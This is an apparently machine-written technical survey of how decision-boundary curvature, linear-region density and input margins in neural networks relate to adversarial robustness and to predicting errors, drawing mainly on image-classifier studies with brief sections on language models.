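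A boundary in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 mutually perpendicular directions along it, and it can bend differently in each, much as a saddle curves up from front to back and down from side to side. The first principal curvature is the largest curvature in any direction along the boundary. The next is the largest among the directions at right angles to the first, and so on. The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, after one removes its component along the normal vector and divides by the length of the gradient.

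The margin limits how sharply the boundary can bend toward the input, which is positive curvature. At the nearest boundary point, the radius of such a bend can't be smaller than the distance to the input, because the boundary would then pass closer to the input somewhere else. With a margin of 1, the curvature is at most 1. The margin doesn't limit how sharply the boundary can bend away from the input.

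### One change that fools a network on many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the classifier's answer when added to almost any image. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) uses two simplified models of the boundary to explain why such patterns can be small. Both models set every image's margin to 1.

The flat model treats the boundary near each image as a flat surface. Suppose the shortest routes to the boundary for all images lie in a space spanned by *m* perpendicular directions. A random vector in that space typically has about 1/√*m* of its length along any one image's shortest route, so a vector a few times √*m* as long as that route reaches the boundary for most images. If random vectors succeed on most images on average, at least one fixed vector must do so. For a linear classifier with ten categories,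 *m* is 9, because the differences between the ten weight vectors span nine dimensions. The required length is then a small multiple of 3 times the shortest route, compared with a multiple of 55 for random noise in 3,072 dimensions.

The flat model doesn't fully account for deep networks. In these networks, the shortest routes to the boundary spread over more directions than there are categories, so the model overestimates how long the pattern must be. It also guarantees only that either adding or subtracting the pattern will push a given image across the boundary. Two images on opposite sides of a flat boundary have to move in opposite directions to cross it, and a fixed pattern moves both the same way.

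In the curved model, the boundary bends towards the images along a shared set of directions. A step from (0, 0) along the *y* axis runs parallel to the flat boundary *x* = 1 and never reaches it. The same step hits the curved boundary *x* = 1 − *y*²/4 after a distance of 2, whether it goes up or down. A single perturbation can therefore push many images across the boundary without following the shortest route for any of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that if the curvature is at least κ in most directions within an *m*-dimensional set, a universal perturbation exists with a length of roughly 1/(κ√*m*) + 1/√κ. This result holds only if the boundary keeps bending over the whole length of the step.

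They then looked for such directions in LeNet, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10. They found the nearest boundary point for each of 100 training images, averaged the Hessians at these points, and kept the directions with the largest positive curvature. The boundary was also positively curved in most of these directions for new images. Random patterns drawn from these directions changed the network's answer on nearly 85% of the new images. Ordinary random noise had to be five times as long to fool the network on most images. An existing search algorithm did about as well as the patterns, but it needed at least 2,000 training images.

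The patterns differed greatly, which may be why retraining a network on a few universal perturbations gives it little protection against the rest. On ImageNet, the curved directions calculated from one network were also mostly positively curved in another, which helps explain why a universal perturbation made for one network often works on others.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, asked what the curved directions do in normal use. They calculated these directions separately for each category and moved test images along them. Along a positively curved direction for "frog", the network classified images of all kinds as frogs, including a deer overlaid with faint diamond stripes. Along negatively curved directions, it stopped classifying frogs as frogs. Jetley and colleagues conclude that networks are most vulnerable in the same directions they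 rely on to classify images, so suppressing the response to these directions also reduces accuracy. This agrees with the finding that networks have small margins in the directions that helped them learn the task.

### Mostly flat, with a few curved directions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, computed all the principal curvatures of the decision boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two small networks. Most of the curvatures were close to zero. The rest were mostly negative, with some positive, so the average was negative. This is compatible with the curved model of universal perturbations, which requires only a few positively curved directions among the 3,071. The limit on positive curvature at the nearest boundary point may partly explain the imbalance.

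Fawzi and colleagues collected 200 curved directions common to many images to test whether these were also the vulnerable ones. A random vector has about 25% of its length within these directions. Adversarial perturbations had 64% on one network and 60% on the other, while the difference between two random images had only about 10%. Noise confined to the 200 directions also changed the network's answers more often than equally strong noise outside them.

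The same study examined the overall shape of the region a network assigns to each category. For 1,000 pairs of ImageNet inputs with the same predicted category, a search always found a path between the two inputs along which the prediction never changed. The search also succeeded when one input was random noise that an attack had pushed into the category. A straight line between two images in a category stayed inside the region about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more images usually fell outside. The regions are thus connected but not convex. Negative curvature also implies that they are not convex, because the boundary of a convex region never bends away from the points inside it.

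Fawzi and colleagues turned the negative average into a detector of adversarial examples. The attack they used, DeepFool, stops just across the boundary. From that side the same surface bends the opposite way, so its average curvature changes from negative to positive. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, the sign alone gave the right answer for 93% to 97% of original and perturbed images. (The row labels in their results table have the signs reversed, but the text and the algorithm agree on this reading.)

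Finding every principal curvature takes too much computation for large images, so the practical version of the detector measures curvature in random directions, averages the results over all rival categories, and flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold. It measures at the input itself instead of searching for the nearest boundary point. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the detector was more than 95% accurate at the best threshold. It also guesses the original answer by choosing the rival category with the highest curvature. This guess was right for 92% of perturbed images on GoogLeNet but only 74% on another network, VGG-19.

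Detection got worse when Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the perturbations by two and by five, because the inputs were then farther from the boundary whose curvature the detector measures. An attacker can easily do the same. Fawzi and colleagues suggest running the detector alongside others that work better on larger perturbations.

### Flattening the loss on purpose

Adversarially trained networks have flatter boundaries, but this could be a side effect of whatever makes them robust. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) tested this with CURE, a method that directly reduces the curvature of the loss without training on adversarial examples.

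The loss can be curved even where the boundary is flat. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, but the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right category, rises along a curve as an input approaches that boundary. Curvature of the loss can also shorten the margin, whereas the bend of the boundary at its nearest point affects only the distance to the boundary in other directions. Suppose the loss has to rise by 1 before the answer becomes wrong, and its slope at the input is 1. If the slope stays constant, the boundary is at a distance of 1. If the loss has a curvature of 4 in that direction, it rises by *d* + 2*d*² over a distance *d*, and the boundary is only 0.5 away.

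Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove upper and lower limits on the margin along these lines, for any loss that is close to quadratic near the input. The limits coincide when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, this alignment averaged 0.43 for a network with ordinary training and 0.90 after extra training on adversarial examples, where 1 is perfect alignment.

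Flattening the loss also makes attacks simpler. When each input value could change by up to 4/255, the ordinary network had 38% accuracy under a one-step attack and 0.2% under a 20-step attack. After the extra adversarial training, accuracy was 61% under the one-step attack and 57% under the 20-step attack. When the loss is flat, the gradient at the starting point leads almost directly to a good attack, so further steps add little. Curvature can therefore indicate how much work an attack will take, and *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* uses it this way.

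CURE takes a trained network and continues training it with an added penalty. For each image, it computes the gradient of the loss at the image and again a short step away, and penalises the squared difference between the two. The step follows the signs of the gradient, because the curvature tends to be large in that direction. The penalty needs two gradient computations per image, compared with about ten for a strong attack during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with a 20-step attack and changes of up to 8/255, the accuracies were as follows:

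| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, unaltered | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Gradient masking could also lower this penalty without moving the boundary. To check for this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked the WideResNet with up to 100 steps, which reduced its accuracy only to 41.1%. An attack that uses no gradients was weaker, leaving accuracy at 44.5%.

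*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack and independently tested the two CURE networks with it. Their accuracy under attack fell to 33.7% and 38.5%, about three percentage points below the original figures. A standard adversarially trained network also lost three points, falling to 44.0%. CURE held up well, given that 13 of the 49 networks in the main comparison lost more than ten points and eight of those lost more than thirty.

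CURE is good evidence that flattening the loss makes a network more robust, and that the flatness of adversarially trained networks isn't merely a side effect. It doesn't isolate curvature completely, because a penalty on differences between gradients can also change the gradients' size, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by 11 to 14 points. Adversarially trained networks were still four to seven points more accurate on attacked images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may have effects that second derivatives don't capture, or that they may have chosen CURE's settings imperfectly.

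### Distance and curvature in many directions

Paiton and colleagues measured both the distance to the boundary and its curvature. They found 50 directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images by repeatedly searching for the nearest boundary point in a direction perpendicular to the earlier ones, keeping every pixel within its valid range.

Some earlier studies chose perpendicular directions and then clipped pixel values to the valid range, which changes the directions. When Paiton and colleagues reproduced one such method on 100 images of handwritten digits, no pair of directions was still perpendicular.

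In a normally trained ResNet-50, moving any of the 100 images an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 along any one of the first ten directions changed the model's answer. In an adversarially trained copy, moving the images the same distance reduced accuracy from 91% to 65% along the first direction, but only to 87% along the tenth.

The boundary could still have been far away between these directions, for example if it reached towards the image in thin spikes. To check, Paiton and colleagues searched for the boundary along 100 random directions within each set. The average distance rose smoothly as they included more of the 50 directions, and the boundary was only occasionally much farther away in between. This is evidence against the older ideas that adversarial examples are isolated pockets and that they come from sharp protrusions of the boundary. However, the averages leave out directions in which the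 boundary lay beyond the valid pixel range. These made up as much as 60% of the sample in the ordinary network, so the true average distance is probably larger.

Paiton and colleagues derived a curvature formula from differential geometry and tested it on spheres, where every principal curvature is 1 divided by the radius. Their formula was correct to within rounding error. One earlier formula, which doesn't scale the gradient to length 1, was off by about 150,000 on a ten-dimensional sphere whose curvatures are all 0.1. The formula Fawzi and colleagues published in 2017 also omits this scaling, though their code may have included it.

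A second earlier formula, which does scale the gradient, also failed the test, but its errors are exactly what one extra zero in the list of curvatures would produce. The zero belongs to the normal direction, which doesn't run along the boundary, and it makes almost no difference among 3,072 values. The correction therefore doesn't by itself overturn earlier findings, such as the finding that boundaries are flat in most directions.

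The new measurements in fact support much of the earlier picture. They cover ten directions for each of 50 images:

- Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures.
- Near images, the average curvature in the ordinary network tended to be negative.
- The boundary was more sharply curved within the directions found by the attack than within random ones.
- Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially close to the images. The effect was smaller within random directions.

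Adversarial training also changed which categories lay nearby. In the ResNet-50, images from eight of the ten categories, all but birds and ships, had a more even mix of neighbouring categories afterwards.

Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected distance and curvature much more than architecture or test accuracy did. ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, the two architectures they compared, gave similar results when trained in the same way. But both are residual networks, and the team trained each combination of architecture and method only once. On handwritten digits, where they repeated the training five times, the results varied little between runs. The evidence that the training method matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that architecture hardly matters.

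### Does curvature identify risky inputs?

These studies compare networks trained differently, or different directions within one network. Predicting which inputs will fail requires comparing the boundary's curvature near many inputs to the same network. None of these studies reports how well curvature ranks individual inputs by their margin, or whether it adds any information beyond the logit margin.

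A correlation between curvature and margin across networks need not hold within each network. Suppose every input to an ordinary network has a small margin and a curvature near 5, while every input to a robust network has a large margin and a curvature near 1. If the inputs from both networks are pooled, curvature separates the fragile from the safe almost perfectly. Within each network, curvature could still be unrelated to margin.

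Geometry also gives a reason for doubt. In their review, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that a curved boundary isn't necessarily easier to attack than a flat one, because fragility depends on the input's distance from the boundary. An input 0.1 from a flat boundary is more fragile than one 10 from a sharply curved boundary. Even if a study found that inputs with small margins had larger positive curvatures, part of that pattern would be automatic, because a small margin raises the limit on positive curvature.

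Curvature could be more useful for changes that don't take the shortest route to the boundary. With equal margins, a boundary that bends towards the input leaves more directions in which a moderate change causes an error. That matters for universal perturbations, which are the same for every image, and for attackers who can't compute the best direction. A study of individual inputs would have to measure these failures and compare inputs with similar margins.

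Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues expect most of it to carry over to language only if distances are meaningful in some representation of the text, such as a model's embedding space. In some detectors for language models, "curvature" refers to the path that a sequence of word representations takes, not to the decision boundary.

### Cost, and networks made of flat pieces

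A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the Hessian for one image and one pair of categories has about 9.4 million entries. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so its Hessian has about 23 billion entries and takes up roughly 90 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

Researchers usually get around this by not writing out the Hessian. They approximate its effect on a single direction by taking the difference between the gradients at two nearby points along that direction and dividing it by the distance between them. This takes two gradient computations for one direction, but more than 150,000 to cover every direction for the larger photograph. Averaging over a few random directions estimates the mean curvature but can miss the few strongly curved directions. Even with their restricted set of directions, Paiton and colleagues limited the curvature analysis of their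 larger network to ten images, with eight directions each.

The exact formula also fails on networks that use the ReLU function, as many image classifiers do. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, which makes the network piecewise linear. Its input space consists of many regions, and within each one the logits are linear functions of the input. All second derivatives of *F* are therefore zero inside a region, so the boundary there is flat. The boundary can bend only where it passes from one region to the next, and the second derivatives don't exist at those points. Similarly, a polygon with a thousand sides looks like a circle, but its curvature is zero along every side and undefined at the corners.

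Comparing gradients at two separate points avoids this problem, because the points can lie in different regions. The result depends on how far apart they are. Comparing two points in the same region gives a curvature of zero for *F*, while comparing points many regions apart measures the overall bend. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that the larger scale is the relevant one for attacks, which also move an input by more than a tiny amount.

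Paiton and colleagues instead replaced ReLU with a smoother function called ELU and trained new networks for the curvature measurements. Accuracy hardly changed, but the measurements don't cover ReLU networks, which the team leaves to future work. In a ReLU network, the decision boundary bends only at the borders between linear regions, so one can instead count the borders near an input.

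## Linear regions: how finely the network divides the space around an input

The units of a ReLU network create borders in the input space where the decision boundary can bend. Counting the borders near an input takes little compute, and several groups have linked the count to robustness. Within a single training run, the count tends to fall as the network becomes harder to attack. The case for using the count to rank inputs or networks by risk is much weaker, because it ignores how much the output changes at each border.

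### How units divide the input space

Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds an offset called the bias, and applies ReLU to the total. The unit is on if the total is positive and off otherwise.

Suppose a network has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and its output is ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) + ReLU(*x* − *y*). The first unit switches on at the line *x* + *y* = 1 and the second at the line *x* = *y*. These two lines divide the plane into four regions. The output is 0 where both units are off, *x* + *y* − 1 where only the first is on, *x* − *y* where only the second is on, and 2*x* − 1 where both are on. The output is linear within each region, and its formula changes only at the lines.

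A deeper network is also a linear function of its input as long as no unit switches on or off, because each layer is then a linear function of the one before. The borders of units in later layers are straight within a region but can bend where they cross the border of an earlier unit. The activation pattern lists which units are on and which are off. Apart from rare coincidences, each pattern that occurs corresponds to one linear region.

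### Counting regions near an input

A network with thousands of units has far too many regions to list, so researchers count them in a small part of the input space. A program called SplineCam computes exactly where each unit's border crosses a two-dimensional slice. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) uses SplineCam on slices through three images from different categories. A handwritten-digit classifier with 88% accuracy had 12,817 regions in its slice. A network that learned its features without labels, using a method called SimCLR, had 84% accuracy and 4,297 regions.

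In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) use a faster method based on sampling. They usually step 0.005 both ways along each of 25 random directions at right angles to each other, which gives 50 points around the input, and they feed these points through the network. If a unit is on at some of the points and off at others, its border must pass between them. They measure local complexity as the number of such units across all layers.

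This method counts borders, which are only a stand-in for regions. Three parallel lines divide a plane into four regions, but three lines that all cross at different points divide it into seven. The sample also covers only 25 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, and each layer distorts the arrangement of the points, especially when the steps are large. Still, on a small network for handwritten digits, the sampled count rose and fell with SplineCam's exact count during training. Sampling around 1,000 ImageNet pictures took about 28 seconds on one graphics card.

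### Many borders but no decision boundary

With a single input, a border between regions is just a kink in a graph. Consider two functions whose decision boundary is wherever their value reaches zero:

*f*(*x*) = 1 + 0.01 × [ReLU(*x* − 0.1) + ReLU(*x* − 0.2) + ReLU(*x* − 0.3)]

*g*(*x*) = 1 − 5 × ReLU(*x* − 0.2)

The functions *f* and *g* both equal 1 at *x* = 0. The function *f* has three kinks nearby but never falls below 1, so it has no decision boundary. The function *g* has one kink, after which it drops to zero at *x* = 0.4. Counting kinks would rank *f* as riskier than *g*. The straight line 1 − 10*x* has no kinks, and its boundary is even closer, at *x* = 0.1.

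Density can therefore predict risk only if training tends to produce networks that are riskier where borders are denser. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* suggested in 2020 that the areas with the most regions might contain adversarial examples, but left testing this to future work.

### Local complexity and the average slope

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, give local complexity a definition that is easier to analyse. They add a little random noise to every bias, which shifts the borders slightly, and ask how much border one should expect per unit of volume around an input. Local complexity is the average of this density over the data. They show that it is approximately

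LC ≈ Σ average of [ ‖∇*z*ᵢ(*x*)‖ × ρᵢ(*z*ᵢ(*x*)) ]

The sum covers all units, and the average counts a unit only at inputs where it can affect the output. Here *z*ᵢ is the unit's total before the bias, ‖∇*z*ᵢ‖ is how fast that total changes with the input, and ρᵢ is the bell-curve density of the noisy bias. A unit contributes most when its total is close to its switching point.

For a single unit *v* × ReLU(*wx* − β), the density at *x* is |*w*| × ρ(*wx*). This expression does not include the output weight *v*, although *v* determines how sharply the output turns at the kink. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the density at *x* = 0 is about 3.0 for *f* and 0.54 for *g*, so the harmless function still counts as more complex under the more careful definition.

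Patel and Montúfar connect local complexity to robustness through total variation (TV), which they define as the average steepness of the network's output over the data. Their bound can be written as

TV ≤ *C*/(*Lc*) × (LC + *e*)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *c* depends on the noise, and *e* stands for two correction terms that can be small. For each layer, the part of the network after it has a Lipschitz constant, which is its steepest slope, and *C* is the largest of these constants. If *C* stays the same and *e* is small, a network with lower local complexity has a lower upper bound on its average slope.

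The bound doesn't work in reverse, so a network with many borders can still be nearly flat, as *f* is. It also doesn't let us compare two networks by local complexity alone, because *C* may differ. *C* is about 0.017 for *f* and 5 for *g*, so it is *C* that distinguishes the two functions. A ReLU network can also produce the steep line 1 − 10*x* with a unit that is always on, which puts no border near the data. In that case the bound can hold only because the correction terms are not negligible.

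Patel and Montúfar prove that a low enough TV rules out adversarial examples near an input, but only for networks with a single input value. To get from an output of 1 to the boundary at 0, the function has to fall by 1, and that fall adds to the average slope. If the data are spread evenly from −1 to 1, their density is 0.5 throughout that range, so a fall of 1 adds at least 0.5 to the average slope. Leaving the noise aside, the average slope of *f* is about 0.012, which is too low for *f* to reach zero anywhere in that range. The average slope of *g* is 2, which is high enough to allow a boundary.

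This argument fails in thousands of dimensions, where the output can drop sharply in a region too thin to affect the average much. Patel and Montúfar also point out that small gradients make it harder for attacks such as PGD to find adversarial examples. This benefit is weaker than it may seem, because gradient masking has the same effect without moving the boundary.

### Regions move away from the data late in training

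The best evidence for a link between linear regions and robustness comes from networks that Humayun and colleagues kept training long after test accuracy had levelled off. A ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 began to resist PGD attacks only after about 10,000 training steps. By 200,000 steps, it was almost as accurate on attacked images as on unaltered ones. Humayun and colleagues call this delayed robustness, and they also found it in several other image classifiers and a small language model. Robustness to AutoAttack also rose late in training.

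Local complexity typically fell at the start of training, rose while the network fitted its training data, and then fell again. The second fall always began before the delayed robustness appeared. It occurred around training images, test images and random points, so the borders between regions had to be gathering somewhere else. SplineCam showed that they had moved towards the decision boundary. In one network, two areas near the boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two areas of the same size away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018.

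Humayun and colleagues call this movement region migration. Density might work as a warning sign in such networks because, if borders concentrate around the decision boundary, an input with many borders nearby is probably close to it. But the experiments compare averages at different stages of training, so they don't test whether, in a finished network, the inputs with the most borders nearby are the ones whose classification a small change can flip.

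The effect also depends on how the network is built. Batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales the values inside a network during training, prevented delayed robustness or greatly postponed it. It works against migration because it places the borders as close to the training data as possible. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet collection, local complexity kept rising. Image classifiers very commonly use this component, so many may never show the pattern. This may be relevant to the finding by Mickisch and colleagues that average margins shrank during most of ordinary training.

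On 1,000 images of handwritten digits, Patel and Montúfar reproduced the late fall in local complexity, along with a fall in total variation and a rise in robustness. With other starting weights, local complexity and total variation changed in a more complicated way. Humayun and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for why the borders first gather around the data and only later move away.

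### Density is a poor guide across networks

*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the number of regions reflects how complicated a network's function is. The study drew 1,024 closed paths through the input space, each joining a training image to slightly shifted copies of itself, and identified essentially every region along each path.

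For comparison, they measured absolute deviation, which is the area between the network's output along a segment and the straight line joining that output's two ends. Between *x* = 0 and *x* = 0.4, this area is 0.0005 for *f* and 0.1 for *g*. It is 200 times larger for *g*, even though *g* has fewer kinks, because it depends on how sharply the output turns. Absolute deviation does not measure risk either, since it is zero for the line 1 − 10*x*.

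In trained networks, the two measures were only weakly correlated across paths, with rank correlations from −0.15 to 0.27 depending on the network and its training. When Gamba and colleagues replaced more of the training labels with random ones, which forces a network to learn a more convoluted function, density rose in a ResNet18 but fell in VGG8, a simpler network.

They also trained ResNet18s of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. As the networks got wider, test error and absolute deviation both rose to a peak and then fell, while density kept rising. A wider network has more units and therefore more borders, but in the widest ones neighbouring regions have increasingly similar linear functions, so crossing a border makes little difference.

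These experiments concern test error, so they don't rule out a link between density and attacks. But they make raw density hard to defend as a way to compare networks of different sizes or designs. The late fall in density that Humayun and colleagues observed is easier to interpret because the number of units stays fixed during training.

A low region count can even be a sign of trouble. Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a component that keeps one type of network from giving every image the same features, and training collapsed. By about step 150, only 5% of the original regions were left. This drop gave an earlier warning of the collapse than the usual sign, a gradual shrinking in the spread of the features, which began only at step 400.

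### What counts as a region in a language model

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. Its attention layers mix information between tokens, and its feed-forward layers then process each token's list separately. If the feed-forward layers used ReLU units, they would divide the space of possible lists into linear regions the same way an image classifier divides the space of images. Each token in a prompt would generally fall in a different region.

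Many language models complicate this picture by replacing ReLU with a smooth function that has no sharp switching point. One such function, SiLU, turns 5 into 4.97 and −5 into −0.03, close to ReLU's 5 and 0, but it turns 0.5 into 0.31, where ReLU gives 0.5. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2024) handles this by treating a token's membership in a region as probabilistic. Attention adds a second complication, because the weights it uses to mix tokens depend on the tokens themselves, so the model as a whole isn't piecewise linear.

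*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how to compute a linear map that reproduces a model's output almost exactly for a given prompt. The map is accurate only for that prompt, not for the neighbouring inputs that a linear region would cover. In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) divide transformer layers into piecewise linear parts, but they argue that counting regions doesn't by itself make a model interpretable. They track which regions a token passes through and what each one means.

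### A test that changes the density

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to change the density of regions as well as observe it during training. Massive activations are a handful of values inside a network that grow many times larger than the rest, and they can push a token away from the borders between regions. For example, if a unit switches on at the line *a* + *b* = 0, the point (1, −0.9) is about 0.07 from that border. If the first value grows to 100, the distance becomes about 70.

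In several image networks and two small language models, massive activations, low local complexity and robustness emerged together during training. The researchers then set the largest activations to zero in three trained networks and, as a control, did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen ones. Consistency in the table is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack:

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
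|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (images) | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 48 |
| ViT Tiny (images) | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62 |
| ViT Tiny (images) | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47 |
| Small GPT (text) | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 12 |
| Small GPT (text) | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43 |
| Small GPT (text) | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 12 |
| Pythia 160M (text) | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M (text) | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
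| Pythia 160M (text) | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

Removing the largest activations raised local complexity and made predictions easier to flip in all three networks, while removing random ones changed little. This is good evidence that massive activations keep borders away from the data. It is weaker evidence that the borders themselves make a network fragile, because removing the largest activations also cut accuracy by more than half in the small GPT and by nearly half in Pythia. A damaged network may have many nearly tied predictions, which would be easy to flip regardless of how many borders were nearby. A better test would raise the density of borders without reducing accuracy.

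The attacks on the language models made small changes to the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and the altered lists need not correspond to any real text. The results therefore provide little evidence about jailbreaks, where an attacker has to write an actual prompt.

### Classifying text by its regions

Balestriero and colleagues use regions to tell toxic prompts to a language model from harmless ones. At each layer, they compute seven numbers that summarise where a prompt's tokens lie. Four are the average, minimum, maximum and spread, across tokens, of the share of units that are on. The other three are the minimum, average and spread of the tokens' distances to the nearest border. Llama2-7B has 32 layers, so each prompt yields 224 numbers. They train a simple linear classifier on these numbers, using labelled prompts.

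On the researchers' own benchmark, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.99 with Llama2-7B and 0.98 with Mistral-7B, while the best of six existing toxicity detectors scored 0.82. But many of the benchmark's toxic examples are ordinary documents with a toxic sentence inserted at random, so the classifier may partly be detecting the abrupt change of subject. On Jigsaw, a public collection of Wikipedia comments, a linear classifier trained on 10% of the training labels averaged 0.86 across six types of toxicity. A more flexible classifier trained on all the labels averaged above 0.99.

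These scores show that a few simple facts about regions carry a lot of information about a text. They don't show that regions can predict a model's failures, because the labels describe the prompt, not the model's response. A model can answer a toxic prompt well or give harmful help with a polite one. To predict failures, the classifier would have to learn from records of when the model misbehaved.

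## Predicting errors on new and shifted data

A classifier in use receives some new images from the same source as its training data and others from a shifted distribution. Labels for these images are often missing or expensive, so a measurement of the decision boundary would be valuable if it could predict which of several models will be most accurate on the new data, or which individual answers not to trust.

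### Margins and test accuracy

Networks with larger margins might do better on new images from the same source. If a training image can change a lot before the network assigns it to a different category, the network should also classify similar new images correctly. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) tested this on 550 image classifiers from a 2020 competition. The classifiers form eight sets, and the networks in each set learned from the same images but differ in settings such as depth and width. All of them fit their training data almost perfectly, so training error can't be used to predict which will do best on test images.

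For each network, Mouton and colleagues averaged the margins of up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. They then ranked the networks by average margin and by test accuracy. The rank correlation τ between the two rankings averaged only 0.24 across the eight sets and was negative in two.

Their explanation is that the nearest boundary point often lies in a direction in which real images don't vary. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, for example, the border pixels are always black. A network may have a small margin because its prediction changes when those pixels turn grey, but this doesn't lower test accuracy because no test image has grey border pixels.

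Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a similar split on an artificial visual task where the correct boundary between categories is known. Test errors were mostly close to that boundary, while adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere. When they allowed only adversarial examples that could have occurred in the data, adversarial errors fell by 90%.

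Mouton and colleagues therefore measured margins only along directions in which the training images vary a lot. They found these directions with principal component analysis, which picks the direction of greatest variation, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. They kept three to eight of these directions and used a modified DeepFool to search for the boundary within them. Suppose two logits differ by 2, and the difference shrinks by 4 per unit of distance along a border pixel and by 0.5 per unit along the one direction in which images vary. The plain margin is 2/√(4² + 0.5²), or about 0.5, but the constrained margin is 2/0.5 = 4.

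The table shows the rank correlation with test accuracy for five of the eight sets and the average over all eight. Hidden margins are distances to the decision boundary measured in the space of a network's internal values, here those of its first layer.

| Training images | Plain margin | Hidden margin | Constrained margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Flowers | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
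| Clothing | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.60 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Average of all eight sets | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

The correlation depends on the choice of directions, as the explanation predicts. It gradually fell as Mouton and colleagues moved to directions with less variation, and it became negative for the CIFAR-10 networks.

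Constrained margins are less reliable for comparing networks of different depths. In the CIFAR-10 set, the relationship between margin and accuracy differed between networks with two convolutional layers and networks with six. The method also did worse than plain margins on CINIC-10 without batch normalisation, and no single setting accounted for this.

High variation is also only a proxy for usefulness. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes a case where it fails. Suppose one category has *x* = −1, the other has *x* = 1, and both range from −100 to 100 in *y*. The data vary most along *y*, but moving along *y* never reaches the boundary at *x* = 0, so the constrained margin is infinite even though the plain margin is 1. The strong results on photographs suggest that this rarely happens with natural images.

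### Errors in noise and the nearest error

Random noise is a simple form of distribution shift, and its link to the margin can be calculated. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the same flat-boundary relation as randomized smoothing. If the noise has standard deviation σ on every input value and the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

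*d* = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away.

The number of dimensions determines the length of the noise, although it does not appear in the formula. With three input values, a typical noise vector has length 0.1 × √3, or 0.17, which is shorter than the distance to the nearest error. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, the length is 5.54, or 24 times that distance, which is why noise rarely reveals a boundary that close.

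Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the flat-boundary prediction. The prediction was least accurate for an adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

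The paper also gives a limit that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of an image wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of those copies are within a distance of 0.23 of an error. For a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps errors as far away as possible, so a classifier can keep most noisy copies far from errors only if it very rarely makes errors in noise.

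The formula is less reliable for predicting errors on a single image. A network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08, which predicts an error at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph. An attack aimed at that category found one at 0.189, but an attack free to aim for any category found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

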